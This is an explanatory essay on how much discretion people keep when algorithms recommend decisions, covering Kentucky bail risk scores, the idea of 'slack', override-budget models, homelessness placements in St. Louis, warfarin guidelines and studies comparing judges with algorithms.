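# Human discretion in algorithm-assisted decisions

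## How people and algorithms share a decision

In algorithm-assisted decision-making, a person receives a *recommendation* from an algorithm, in the form of a score, a label or a proposed action, before deciding a case. The algorithm may be a checklist whose points a clerk adds up, or it may be the language model inside a chatbot. Judges consult algorithms when deciding who waits for trial in jail, loan officers when deciding who gets credit, and therapists when deciding whether a patient needs to be hospitalized. *Discretion* is the authority to choose among several permitted decisions, and an *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation. People disagree about how much discretion decision-makers should keep once they have a recommendation, and about whether it should include overriding the recommendation without a good reason.

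### One bail case, from file to ruling

Police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on August 3, 2018. He faced charges for two traffic violations, a gun offense, and possession of cocaine and marijuana (Musgrave and Desrochers, 2019, *Justice by geography*). District judge Megan Thornton had to decide whether he would wait for his trial at home or stay in jail unless he paid money bail, a sum that a defendant posts to leave jail. Bail is supposed to bring defendants back to court and protect the public in the meantime.

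*Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes how staff at the state's Pretrial Services office prepare a defendant's file for the judge. One employee enters the police citation into a database and interviews the defendant. Another fills in the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again while on release. Since January 2017, staff have also had to check whether the defendant qualifies for release without a judge, which the state's Supreme Court allows for low- and moderate-risk people facing non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanor charges. For everyone else, staff must call a judge within 24 hours of booking.

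The Public Safety Assessment calculates its score by adding whole-number weights for nine risk factors. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) lists all twelve questions, with their points, from the checklist that Kentucky used before it, until mid-2013. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points. Prior misdemeanor convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a verified local address for the past twelve months added two points each. A defendant with only those four marks had 13 points and was labeled "moderate risk". If the officer also could not verify a job or other means of support, the total rose to 14 and the label changed to "high risk". The judge heard the label but not the points, so a defendant with 13 points was described the same way as one with 6.

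The judge receives more than the risk label. According to Darcy, the staff supply the citation with its account of the incident, the defendant's record in Kentucky's courts, and any record from other states. This usually happens by telephone, and the judge rules within a few minutes. The defendant is not on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges. Albright listened to eight sample calls from Pretrial Services' website, in which the judge learned the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges, and the police report's account of the incident.

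Under a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011, judges also receive a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. They receive no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Thornton set White's bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and White spent 83 days in jail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, does not give White's risk score, so it is unclear from this account whether Thornton overrode a recommendation. He did if White was rated low or moderate risk, but not if White was rated high risk, because there would have been no recommendation to override.

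Judges in Kentucky can override a recommendation with little effort. The judge has to give a reason, but Albright reports that a few words to the officer on the phone are enough. The Marshall Project's *Kentucky's Protracted Struggle to Get Rid of Bail* (2015) describes judges who just write or say "flight risk" or "danger". The officer then records the decision and sends the paperwork to the jail. If the defendant has not paid within 24 hours, the officer tells the court, and the judge may change the bail. Otherwise, the next opportunity to change it usually comes at the defendant's first appearance in court. The judge does not have to show that money bail will work better than release would have. This freedom to depart from a recommendation without proving that the departure improves anything can be called slack.

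### Four arrangements

Albright sorts systems of this kind by how heavily they rely on the algorithm:

1. People decide with no algorithmic information.
2. People receive a prediction, such as "moderate risk", and make of it what they will.
3. People receive a prediction and a recommended action.
4. A rule converts the algorithm's output into the outcome, and nobody decides the individual case.

Kentucky has used most of this range. Before June 2011, judges could be told a defendant's risk level but got no advice on how to use it, which is the second arrangement. The new law moved them to the third. The state also releases some misdemeanor defendants without involving a judge, which comes close to the fourth. Two people booked into the same jail on the same night may now be handled under different arrangements because their charges differ.

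Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a value judgment. A risk score ranks defendants, but someone has to decide how much risk the public should bear before a defendant must pay bail to go home. Kentucky's legislature set the cutoff between 13 and 14 points, which meant recommending release without money bail in about 90 percent of cases. Judges had previously granted it in only about 32 percent. Albright calculates that, with the same predictions, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4 to match what judges were already doing.

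Albright uses "recommendation" only for the proposed action. A broader definition would also cover a score alone, and there is some reason to adopt it, because people tend to treat a label as an instruction. Albright quotes a school therapist who found it hard to imagine being told that someone is high risk and then "just going to let them go". But under the broader definition, it can be unclear whether a decision is an override when a system gives only a score, since nobody has specified what action "moderate risk" calls for.

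Pennsylvania has a system that fits none of the four neatly. Since 2020 its criminal courts have had a sentencing instrument that scores a defendant's risk of reconviction from 0 to 18, but the judge does not see the score. Pruss (2023) explains in *Ghosting the Machine* that the judge instead sees a small box reading "Additional Information" if the risk is either low or high, and "NA" if it lies in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to gather more facts, usually by ordering a background report. The judge therefore gets a recommendation without the prediction behind it, and cannot tell from the box whether the defendant's risk is low or high.

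Most other fields also use a range of arrangements. An employer can have managers read applications with no score attached, show them a test result, add a recommendation to interview or reject, or let software reject everyone below a cut-off. Lending often uses the third of these arrangements. In McKay's example, the firm recommends denying applications below a threshold, and an employee makes the final decision. Public benefits are closer to the fourth when a program's finding on eligibility settles the claim. A child-protection worker who sees a family's risk score and then decides whether to investigate is working under the second or third. In mental health care, a system may predict that a patient will self-harm and may also recommend admission, but a professional decides.

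A chatbot's advice is harder to classify because the arrangement depends on what the user asks. Someone who asks how often a drug causes side effects gets something like a prediction. If they then ask whether to take the drug, they get a recommended action, though neither answer is binding. An assistant that is allowed to send emails or make purchases on its own comes closer to the fourth arrangement, although the user chose to give that permission and can usually withdraw it.

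### Why officials have discretion at all

Governments could run the whole bail system on the fourth arrangement, but mostly they have not. This reflects an old problem in administration, which lawyers describe as a choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as "release everyone who scores 13 or less", has clear terms and a fixed consequence, which makes decisions predictable and consistent. A standard, such as "set the lowest bail that will secure the defendant's return and the public's safety", states an aim and leaves its application to whoever has the case, so that the decision can fit the circumstances.

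Kentucky's bail statute combines a rule with judicial discretion. In the text FindLaw publishes, the court "shall" release a defendant who poses a low risk of flight and is not likely to be a danger to others. But the court decides whether the defendant meets those conditions, and it must consider the risk assessment "along with" other statutory factors. A judge who disagrees with the score can therefore find that the defendant does not meet them. Julie Goodman, a Fayette County judge, told The Marshall Project that the assessment was a good tool but "nothing other than a tool", and the statute's wording gives her view some support.

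The standard account of why officials have this latitude comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who called judges, police officers, teachers and social workers *street-level bureaucrats*, public employees who deal with people directly and decide how a general policy applies to each of them. In Lipsky's theory, discretion is their ability to use their own judgment when carrying out policy on complex and uncertain problems. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, divide discretion into professional expertise, value judgments and rules of thumb. The division is useful because an algorithm affects each part differently. A good prediction may well be more accurate than a caseworker's rule of thumb, but deciding how much weight to give a child's attachment to a parent against a risk of neglect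 still requires a value judgment.

Lipsky saw an "essential paradox" in the work of street-level bureaucrats. They must treat everyone alike by following rules written in advance, but they must also respond to the person in front of them, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) gives arguments for and against discretion. It makes a citizen's treatment depend on the judgment and morality of the unelected official handling the case, which risks bias or arbitrariness. However, public policies have vague and conflicting goals, rule-writers can't foresee every situation, and many people believe that a government decision should respond to the circumstances of the person it affects. Like earlier writers, Green holds that there is no objectively correct balance.

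Release decisions in Kentucky give good reason to demand equal treatment. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, defendants were released without monetary conditions in 5 percent of cases in McCracken County and 68 percent in Martin County. Differences in the cases themselves could explain some of that gap, but the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2021) also cites studies in which release conditions varied significantly across the state for defendants in similar circumstances.

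In this argument, algorithms are a new way of writing rules. According to Green, they appeal to governments because of their promised accuracy and consistency, but cause alarm because they can be wrong or biased and cannot adapt to unusual cases. Keeping a person in the decision seems to combine the algorithm's accuracy and consistency with a person's ability to adapt, and legislators in several jurisdictions have required some form of human oversight by law.

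### Whose decision, and whose life

Arguments about discretion often fail to distinguish the interests of the person who decides, the person affected, and the institution that set up the arrangement. In White's case, these were a judge, a defendant, and the state of Kentucky. From jail, White told reporters that he wished "they would either let me out or just get this over with". The state had passed its 2011 law after its incarcerated population had grown for years, and it wanted fewer people to stay locked up because they lacked money.

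If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. McKay points out that loan officers and clinicians are in the same position, since a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, and that seeing only one kind of mistake may push all of them toward harshness.

Albright builds the asymmetry into a model in which the judge compares the expected harm to their own reputation from releasing the defendant and from setting money bail. For release, the expected harm is the probability of misconduct times the blame that would follow. For bail, it is the probability that the defendant stays in jail times the blame for that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of misconduct is 10 percent and the judge would receive 50 units of blame for it, while bail would certainly keep the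 defendant in jail and bring 2 units of blame. The expected harm is 5 units for release and 2 for bail, so the judge sets bail. If the legislature then recommends release, it shares the blame for any misconduct, and the judge's part falls to 15 units. The expected harm from release drops to 1.5 units, so the judge releases the defendant even though the estimated risk is the same.

Discretion can be defended on the basis of any of these interests, but the different defenses support different conclusions. If judges should have discretion so that they can follow their own consciences, that gives White no obvious reason to accept 83 days in jail. A defense on White's behalf would be that somebody should look at his particular circumstances, which might mean giving the judge less freedom, for example by imposing a duty to give real reasons. An institution may want discretion simply because it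 expects people to catch the system's errors, and it should stop wanting discretion if they don't catch them.

Decisions about one's own life differ from decisions about other people. A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job makes the decision and mostly lives with the result, and the institution involved is the company that built the assistant. An appeal to autonomy, meaning the governing of one's own life by one's own judgment and values, is most natural in such cases. Autonomy of this kind does not entitle a judge to govern White's life. Some cases fall in between. A doctor who overrides a diagnostic system is deciding about somebody else, but the patient may still refuse the treatment. A parent may also ignore an assistant's advice about a sick child, but the child bears the consequences.

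Some argue that people who receive an algorithm's recommendation should keep the discretion to decide without it, or even erratically, because this protects their agency and free will. Others argue that such discretion is just inefficiency that makes decisions worse and less equal, with no benefit in return.

Choosing how people and algorithms should share a decision requires answers to narrower questions. Is the freedom to decide badly valuable in itself, even when a bad decision harms someone else? What may a defendant or benefits claimant demand of whoever decides their case? How often do human overrides correct a system's mistakes, and how often do they add new ones? Do people who must approve every output still judge each case, or do they show automation bias, following the system instead of checking the evidence they have? If their judgment is worth keeping, which designs keep them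 using it, and how much should an AI assistant leave for its user to work out?

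## Slack and how it differs from discretion, noise and error

Kentucky's judges have *slack*, because they must give a reason for departing from a recommendation but don't have to show that the departure improves the outcome. Slack is easy to confuse with discretion, noise or error, and an argument about one often doesn't hold for another.

### What counts as slack

A person has slack in a case if the rules allow at least one decision other than the recommended one, even if the person cannot show that it serves the institution's goal better. Slack depends on the rules, not on which decisions the person makes, so a judge who follows every recommendation has as much slack as a colleague under the same rules who ignores half of them.

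Anyone who has slack also has discretion, but a person can have discretion with little or no slack. Suppose a hospital's system recommends admitting a patient, and the doctor may discharge the patient only after convincing a senior colleague that the evidence favors it. The doctor has discretion, because both decisions are possible, but has almost no slack.

Slack comes in degrees, because an institution can require no justification, a stated reason, evidence, or something close to proof. Kentucky's requirement narrows the judge's slack only a little, because a reason such as "flight risk" doesn't show that bail is better than release in the case at hand.

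The "outcome" in the definition is whatever the institution is trying to achieve. A judge might release a defendant because she finds jail before trial unjust, even though she expects the defendant to miss a court date. She can't show an improvement by the state's measure and isn't trying to. Slack lets her act on a value that the measure leaves out, but it also lets a lazy colleague make decisions for no good reason.

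### Weak and strong discretion

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, distinguished three senses of discretion, two weak and one strong. Officials have weak discretion if applying the standards that bind them takes judgment, as when a sergeant is ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol. They also have weak discretion if nobody can overturn their decision, as with an umpire whose call is final. They have strong discretion if the authority has set no standard for the choice, as when the sergeant is ordered to take any five men.

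Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that Dworkin wanted to distinguish these because an official can have the final say and still be wrong. He thought that the Legal Realists, a school of legal theorists, had confused having the final say with being right. The notes add that even an official with strong discretion can be criticized, by standards other than those of the authority that granted it. A sergeant who may take any five men and picks the five he dislikes has obeyed his orders, but we can still call him spiteful.

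Slack concerns who has to prove what, so it matches none of Dworkin's senses of discretion exactly. Kentucky's bail statute sets a standard, so the state's judges have only weak discretion. They can be wrong by that standard, but they do not have to show anyone that they are right. Slack also differs from finality, because a higher court may be able to reverse a bail decision that the judge never had to prove beneficial, and a panel whose rulings are final may still have to publish its evidence. Strong discretion does bring slack, since without a standard there is nothing to measure an improvement against.

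Computer scientists sometimes use "discretion" to mean a habit. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, call a person's idiosyncratic tendency to accept or reject advice "algorithm discretion behavior". Their system, which they tested only with simulated people, estimates the probability that a particular person will accept advice that contradicts their own first judgment, and gives no advice if the estimate is below 50 percent. The person keeps all their authority and slack but has fewer recommendations to override, because the system withholds the ones it expects them to reject. A low override rate under such a system is therefore weak evidence of how independently people are deciding.

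### Spare resources, noise and error

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March used *organizational slack* to mean the resources a firm has beyond what it must pay to keep members such as employees and shareholders participating. Spare staff and generous budgets, for example, help a firm absorb a bad year. Slack over a recommendation is permission not to follow it, rather than a resource. A homelessness service with twenty empty apartments has organizational slack even if its caseworkers must follow every recommendation.

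In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical. Some of it comes from differences between people, such as one judge being harsher than another, and some from the same person judging differently on different occasions. A court could measure its noise without knowing the right answer to any case, by giving several judges the same file and comparing their decisions.

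Noise is only one part of error. For numerical judgments, the average squared error equals the square of the bias (the average error) plus the square of the noise (the standard deviation of the errors). Suppose a defendant's true risk of missing court is 20 percent. If one judge estimates 10 percent and another estimates 30 percent, their average is right, so the bias is 0 and the noise is 10 points. If both estimate 30 percent, the bias is 10 points and the noise is 0. The average squared error is 100 in both cases.

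Slack allows noise but does not always produce it. If every judge in a state departs from the recommendation in the same cases, they all use slack but produce no noise. Noise can also occur where there is no slack, for example when two clerks must apply the same checklist but read a police report differently. Calling the variation "unwanted" assumes that nothing is gained from it, which some defenders of human judgment dispute.

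A decision can be an error even when it follows the algorithm's recommendation. On Kentucky's old checklist, an officer's failure to record a defendant's job could change the label to "high risk". A judge who then set bail because of that label would be acting on a mistake. A bad result is also weak evidence of an error. If a judge releases ten people who each have a 10 percent chance of missing court, at least one will probably miss it, even if all ten releases were sensible.

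### Four test cases

Suppose a judge receives a recommendation to release a defendant, flips a coin, and sets bail because it lands on tails. The judge is relying on slack, because nobody will ask for proof that bail works better. But Kentucky's statute tells the court to consider the defendant's risk of flight and danger to others, and a judge who flips a coin hasn't done that, even if the coin lands on release. Slack removes only the burden of proving an improvement, not the judge's other duties. The coin also creates noise, since an identical defendant might be released an hour later, but it doesn't necessarily produce an error, since bail may be the right decision for this defendant. Under strong discretion, flipping a coin would breach no duty, just as a sergeant who may take any five men can choose them by drawing lots.

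Suppose a system recommends stopping a family's benefits because the mother missed an interview. A clerk speaks to her and continues the payments, but can't explain why afterwards. If the office required evidence, or even an honest reason, the clerk would have had to stop the payments, so this decision depends on slack more than most. One decision isn't enough to tell whether it is noise. It is noise if it depends on her mood, but if she would spare the same families on any day, she is probably responding to something she can't put into words. Slack concerns the clerk's rights, so whether the family had a right to mercy is a separate question.

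A caseworker can improve an outcome for a bad reason. Suppose she overrides the recommendation and gives a family a place in long-term housing because the father supports her football team, and the family turns out to benefit more from it than anyone else on the list would have. She still needed slack to do this, because she couldn't have shown beforehand that it would improve the outcome. An office that checked only results would praise her and miss the risk that she might turn down the next family for supporting a different team.

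A doctor who decides whether to admit patients without ever opening the system's risk score is using unaided judgment. Some of these decisions will match the system's recommendation by coincidence, and the rest will count as overrides even though the doctor never considered the advice. Slack doesn't settle whether the doctor may ignore the score. Kentucky's courts, for example, may disagree with a risk assessment but must consider it first. An institution that wants to protect unaided judgment has to separately give people permission to ignore the advice.

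### A budget of overrides

Slack could be unlimited, or an institution could ration it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has K overrides to use over T periods. They argue that real overrides are similarly limited, because housing places run out and supervisors notice frequent departures.

In each period, two households arrive and there is one place to give. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off. The caseworker can override the rule and give the place to the other household, which raises total welfare if that household would benefit more. In an invented example, the worse-off household has a welfare of 2 and would gain 3 from the place, while the other has a welfare of 6 and would gain 8. Total welfare is 11 under the default and 16 under an override. The override therefore gains 5, which is 8 minus 3, because the households'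 starting points cancel out. If the worse-off household would benefit at least as much as the other, the caseworker saves the override and the gain is zero.

The caseworker sees the gain in the current period but not in later ones, and can't go back to an earlier case. Let V(τ, k) be the highest total welfare the caseworker can expect with τ periods left, counting the current one, and k overrides left. Saving the override leads to V(τ − 1, k). Using it brings the gain now but leads to V(τ − 1, k − 1). The caseworker should therefore override when the gain is at least

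V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

which is what the override would be worth if saved. In the last period a saved override is worth nothing, so the caseworker should take any gain at all, and the earlier thresholds follow by working backward from there. The threshold is also zero if there are at least as many overrides as periods.

The following illustration uses two periods and one override. Half of the cases offer no gain, and the other half offer a gain spread evenly between 0 and 10.

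- If the caseworker saves the override for the second period, there is a one-half chance of a gain that averages 5. The saved override is worth 2.5, so that is the threshold in the first period.
- The gain in the first period reaches 2.5 with probability 0.375, and then averages 6.25. With probability 0.625 the caseworker saves the override, which is worth 2.5. The expected total is 0.375 × 6.25 + 0.625 × 2.5, or about 3.91.
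- A caseworker who takes the first gain of any size expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.5, or 3.75.
- A caseworker with no limit takes every gain and expects 2.5 in each period, or 5.

Patience adds only 0.16 in this example because the gains are fairly similar. Suppose instead that half of the cases still offer a gain, but nine out of ten gains are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 41. The average gain is still 5, so the threshold is still 2.5. The caseworker passes up the small gains in the first period and uses the override then only 5 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent before. The expected total is 0.05 × 41 + 0.95 × 2.5, or about 4.43, while taking the first gain still yields 3.75. When most of the benefit comes from a few cases, a caseworker who uses an override on an ordinary case risks having none left for a family in an emergency.

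The main theorem of Pokharel and colleagues generalizes this. If every household's benefit doubles, the gains double and so does the threshold, so the caseworker overrides just as often. Adding the same amount to every benefit changes neither the gains nor the threshold, because it cancels when one household's benefit is subtracted from the other's. Only the shape of the distribution matters. In one simulation, they kept the average benefit the same but made very large benefits more common. The first-period threshold rose from 0.371 to 0.581, so a gain of 0.5 would no longer justify an override, and the chance of an early override fell from 33.2 to 27.9 percent.

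### Overrides in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more intensive support. They had no scoring formula at the time, and so no recommendations to override. The researchers reconstructed a routine by training a short decision tree on 34 facts about each household, and counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction. About 21 percent of placements were overrides by this measure.

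Their earlier study of the same service, *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023), had found that a few simple rules predicted many placements. One rule assigned women under 19 who headed a household to transitional housing. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a household that received a service above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The short decision trees containing the simple rules scored 0.76 for shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing, while a much more flexible model using the same facts scored 0.95 and 0.94. Many departures from the simple rules were therefore predictable, which they would not have been if caseworkers had departed at random. The study also estimated that households moved up to transitional housing benefited more than randomly chosen ones would have.

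Predictability doesn't show that the departures were wise, since a consistent prejudice would be predictable too. It also makes it harder to tell which departures in these data are really overrides, because a predictable one might be part of the routine that the short tree was too simple to capture. The 2026 study checked this by varying the tree. The override rate was 23.4 percent with the shallowest tree, 19.7 percent with the deepest, and 18.8 percent with the flexible model. The measured amount of discretion therefore depends partly on how the researcher describes the routine, though most of it remained under every description.

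In the 2026 study, Pokharel and colleagues examined when caseworkers departed from the routine. After a week in which 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing, caseworkers had 19 percent lower odds of denying it to a household the tree had assigned there. Their odds of moving a household up to it were 10 percent higher, but that result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Pokharel and colleagues sometimes call these free places "slack", which is close to Cyert and March's sense. Caseworkers gained no new authority when more housing was free, but they seem to have used the authority they had differently.

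The odds of an override were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 percent lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year starts. The model predicts early use of this kind when gains are fairly similar, but the researchers caution that the calendar results are only descriptive. Fewer staff work on weekends, and families who wait until Monday may arrive in worse shape, which could raise the override rate without any rationing. The researchers found no evidence that overrides became more sensitive to the number of remaining places as the fiscal year went on. They treat the link between overrides and free places as a consistency check, because any theory in which discretion responds to scarcity would predict it.

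These caveats leave rather little support for the idea that caseworkers manage a budget of overrides. Nobody observed the gains caseworkers thought they saw or told them they had a budget.

### What the model leaves out

The caseworker in the model has slack, since nobody asks for proof of a gain, but also sees every gain perfectly and never makes an override that lowers total welfare. Pokharel and colleagues build this in by setting the gain to zero whenever the default is better. Without that floor, an override would be as likely to lose a given amount as to gain it, because both households' benefits come from the same distribution. A caseworker who chose cases at random would then add nothing on average, however many overrides they had.

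All of the value in the model comes from picking the right cases. The model is a good argument for discretion, because it shows what an institution loses by forbidding departures that help, but it isn't an argument for slack, because it assigns no value to the freedom to make departures that don't help. It supports the merciful clerk only if her mercy raises total welfare, and the doctor who ignores the score only if unaided judgment turns out to be better.

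Using the word "help" also involves a value judgment. The default rule serves the neediest household first, and every override in the model takes a place away from that household. Someone who thinks the neediest have the strongest claim could accept all the mathematics and still consider each override morally wrong.

The model provides an indirect argument for slack. Caseworkers may see gains that they can't prove, because they learned something in a conversation that isn't in the file. Suppose, in the two-period illustration, that they could prove only half of the gains, whatever their size. If the office demanded proof, a usable gain would turn up in a quarter of cases instead of half, and the expected total would fall from 3.91 to about 2.21. Allowing unproven overrides would recover the difference, but it would also allow overrides by caseworkers who are wrong about what they saw. Whether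 that is worthwhile depends on how good people's overrides are. Even if it is, the argument justifies tolerating slack only where good overrides require it, which doesn't cover the judge who flips a coin.

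## The argument that discretion is only inefficiency

Critics of discretion think most overrides are bad and that allowing them is a waste. Their argument has four premises:

1. The decision has a goal that somebody can measure.
2. The system serves that goal better than people do.
3. People's overrides carry no information that the system lacks.
4. Nothing counts except the outcome.

If all four are true, overrides make decisions worse on average and have no offsetting benefit. The institution should then automate the decision or make people follow the recommendation.

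The premises have to hold for the particular decision. A hospital might be right to forbid overrides of a dosing calculator but wrong to forbid them in discharge decisions. The critic also needs the premise about information, because a system that decides better than people may still be wrong in 10 percent of cases, and someone who could recognize those cases would improve on it.

### Whether anyone can measure the goal

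Pretrial release suits the argument well because the law can limit judges to a narrow goal. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there may consider only the risk of *pretrial misconduct*, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends, and court records show both. Sentencing is harder to study in this way because the law lets judges pursue several aims at once.

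Even this narrow measure has gaps. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on what defendants do, and the measure leaves out how jail affects the people held there. The reply that judges should pursue only their legal mandate assumes that the legislature chose the right goal.

The problem is worse when a goal has two parts and researchers can measure only one of them. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises a person's risk of stroke about fivefold. The blood thinner warfarin prevents many of these strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding. Under American guidelines since 2006, doctors are supposed to decide on treatment using the CHADS2 score, which covers the risk of stroke but not of bleeding. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke.

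Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, examined how nearly 5,800 physicians in the US veterans' health system treated about 113,000 newly diagnosed patients. They searched the physicians' notes for the first mention of the score and found that physicians who knew about it still departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases. They then used data from eight randomized trials to estimate how much warfarin would lower each patient's risk of stroke. They concluded that physicians chose patients for the drug about as well as random selection would have. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 14 percent more strokes for each bleed caused. A better score, built from the trial data, would have prevented 22 percent more.

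This conclusion assumed that the trial results carried over to veterans and that physicians weren't responding to something about their patients that the trials had not recorded. The same five researchers presented a very different picture in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025). They pointed out that the trials could provide little evidence about which patients warfarin causes to bleed. The trial patients also had a lower baseline risk of bleeding than the veterans, 2.7 percent compared with 5.0 percent. And the patients whom warfarin protects most from strokes tended to have a higher baseline risk of bleeding.

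They therefore compared physicians with the score under two assumptions. If the bleeding warfarin causes is unrelated to how much it protects a patient from strokes, no physicians did better than the score. If that bleeding is proportional to the patient's existing risk of bleeding, more than 90 percent did better, and following the score could be worse than treating patients at random.

Both analyses considered the same decisions by physicians, which look like mistakes or good judgment depending on a fact about bleeding that nobody has managed to measure. The 2025 results undermine the earlier case for making physicians follow the score, but they don't establish that the physicians were right, because they come from a slide presentation and a simulation of physicians' behavior.

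### Whether the system serves the goal better

Many systems predict better than people. Angelova and colleagues cite influential earlier research in which algorithms substantially outperformed bail judges working alone. But such comparisons describe a system that works as designed, and the people using it also have to deal with its output when it malfunctions.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a system that gave risk scores to staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline and decided which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The screeners followed the system's recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, so they were presumably responding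 to what the caller said or to the family's records.

The screeners could therefore tell good scores from bad ones to some extent. This does not mean that they caught every bad score or that the children were better off. But a county that had automated these decisions because the system was normally accurate would have acted on every faulty score.

### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a system answers yes or no, and both kinds of error cost the same. Overriding a wrong recommendation removes an error, and overriding a right one adds an error. If people make *n* overrides and *r* of them are right, they remove *r* errors and add *n* − *r*. The number of errors therefore changes by

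(*n* − *r*) − *r* = *n* − 2*r*.

Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. People override it 120 times, 50 of them correctly. They remove 50 errors and add 70, so the total rises from 100 to 120. They would have needed 60 correct overrides to keep the total at 100.

The people in the example do better than chance, however. The system is wrong in 10 percent of cases, so 120 random overrides would be right about 12 times and would leave 196 errors. They are right 42 percent of the time, about four times as often. They clearly know something that the system doesn't, but they still make the results worse. The critic therefore doesn't need to assume that overrides carry no information, because the argument still works if they carry some but most of them are wrong.

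The more accurate the system, the stronger the information needed to justify overriding it. If the system is right in 90 percent of cases, the odds are nine to one against an override before the person has noticed anything unusual. An override is more likely to be right than wrong only if what the person noticed is more than nine times as likely to occur when the system is wrong as when it is right. If the system improves to 99 percent, the clue has to be more than 99 times as likely, so a hunch that once justified an override may no longer do so.

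The total can also hide a group of good overrides. Suppose 30 of the 120 overrides followed a conversation with the person affected, and 25 of those were right, as were 25 of the other 90. If the institution had allowed only the 30, it would have removed 25 errors and added 5, leaving 80. This is fewer than the 100 errors the system makes without overrides, so the harm done by the average override doesn't justify banning all of them. In practice, the difficulty is recognizing the good ones in advance.

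Errors also rarely do equal harm. Let *a* be the harm from the error an override might create and *b* the harm from the error it might remove. The override is worthwhile if its probability of being right is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). Suppose that failing to investigate when a child is in danger is nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Overriding "do not investigate" is then worthwhile if it is right more than 10 percent of the time, while overriding "investigate" has to be right more than 90 percent of the time. People who disagree about how harmful each error is can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same record of overrides is good.

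### Judges compared with an algorithm

Real courts have no list of the algorithm's errors, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how judges compared with it. Their data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only when the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

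Some judges released just over 70 percent of defendants, and others more than 95 percent. A stricter judge might see less misconduct just because she takes fewer chances, so comparing misconduct rates alone could make strictness look like skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5 percent. The algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 12 of those would have committed misconduct, its rate is 15 percent, and the judge did worse by 2.5 percentage points. A judge who ranked defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm would show no difference, however many she released.

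The 12 doesn't appear in any record, because the judge kept some of the algorithm's 80 defendants in jail and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Economists call this a selection problem. Researchers can't just use the outcomes of released defendants with the same scores, because the judges who released them may have seen something reassuring. They also learn almost nothing by assuming the best or the worst about everyone in jail, since the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

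Angelova and colleagues solved the problem using the court's schedule. Which judge handled a case depended on who was working that shift, so defendants arrested at the same time and place got different judges more or less at random. Any two judges should therefore have seen similar defendants. The method has four steps:

1. Take all defendants with a risk score at or below some cutoff.
2. For each judge, calculate what share of this group the judge released, and what share of those released committed misconduct.
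3. Plot the judges as points, draw a straight line through them, and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. Judges close to that end released nearly everyone, so their cases show roughly what happens when everyone in the group goes free.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs and join up the results. This gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

At the judges' existing release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent could have had less misconduct by releasing the same share of defendants at random. Angelova and colleagues give the same 90 and 10 percent in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

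The comparison with chance is the least certain of these results. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90 percent figure, so the true share could easily be nearer half. The estimates are too imprecise to show reliably how any one judge performed, but the differences between judges weren't just luck. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64.

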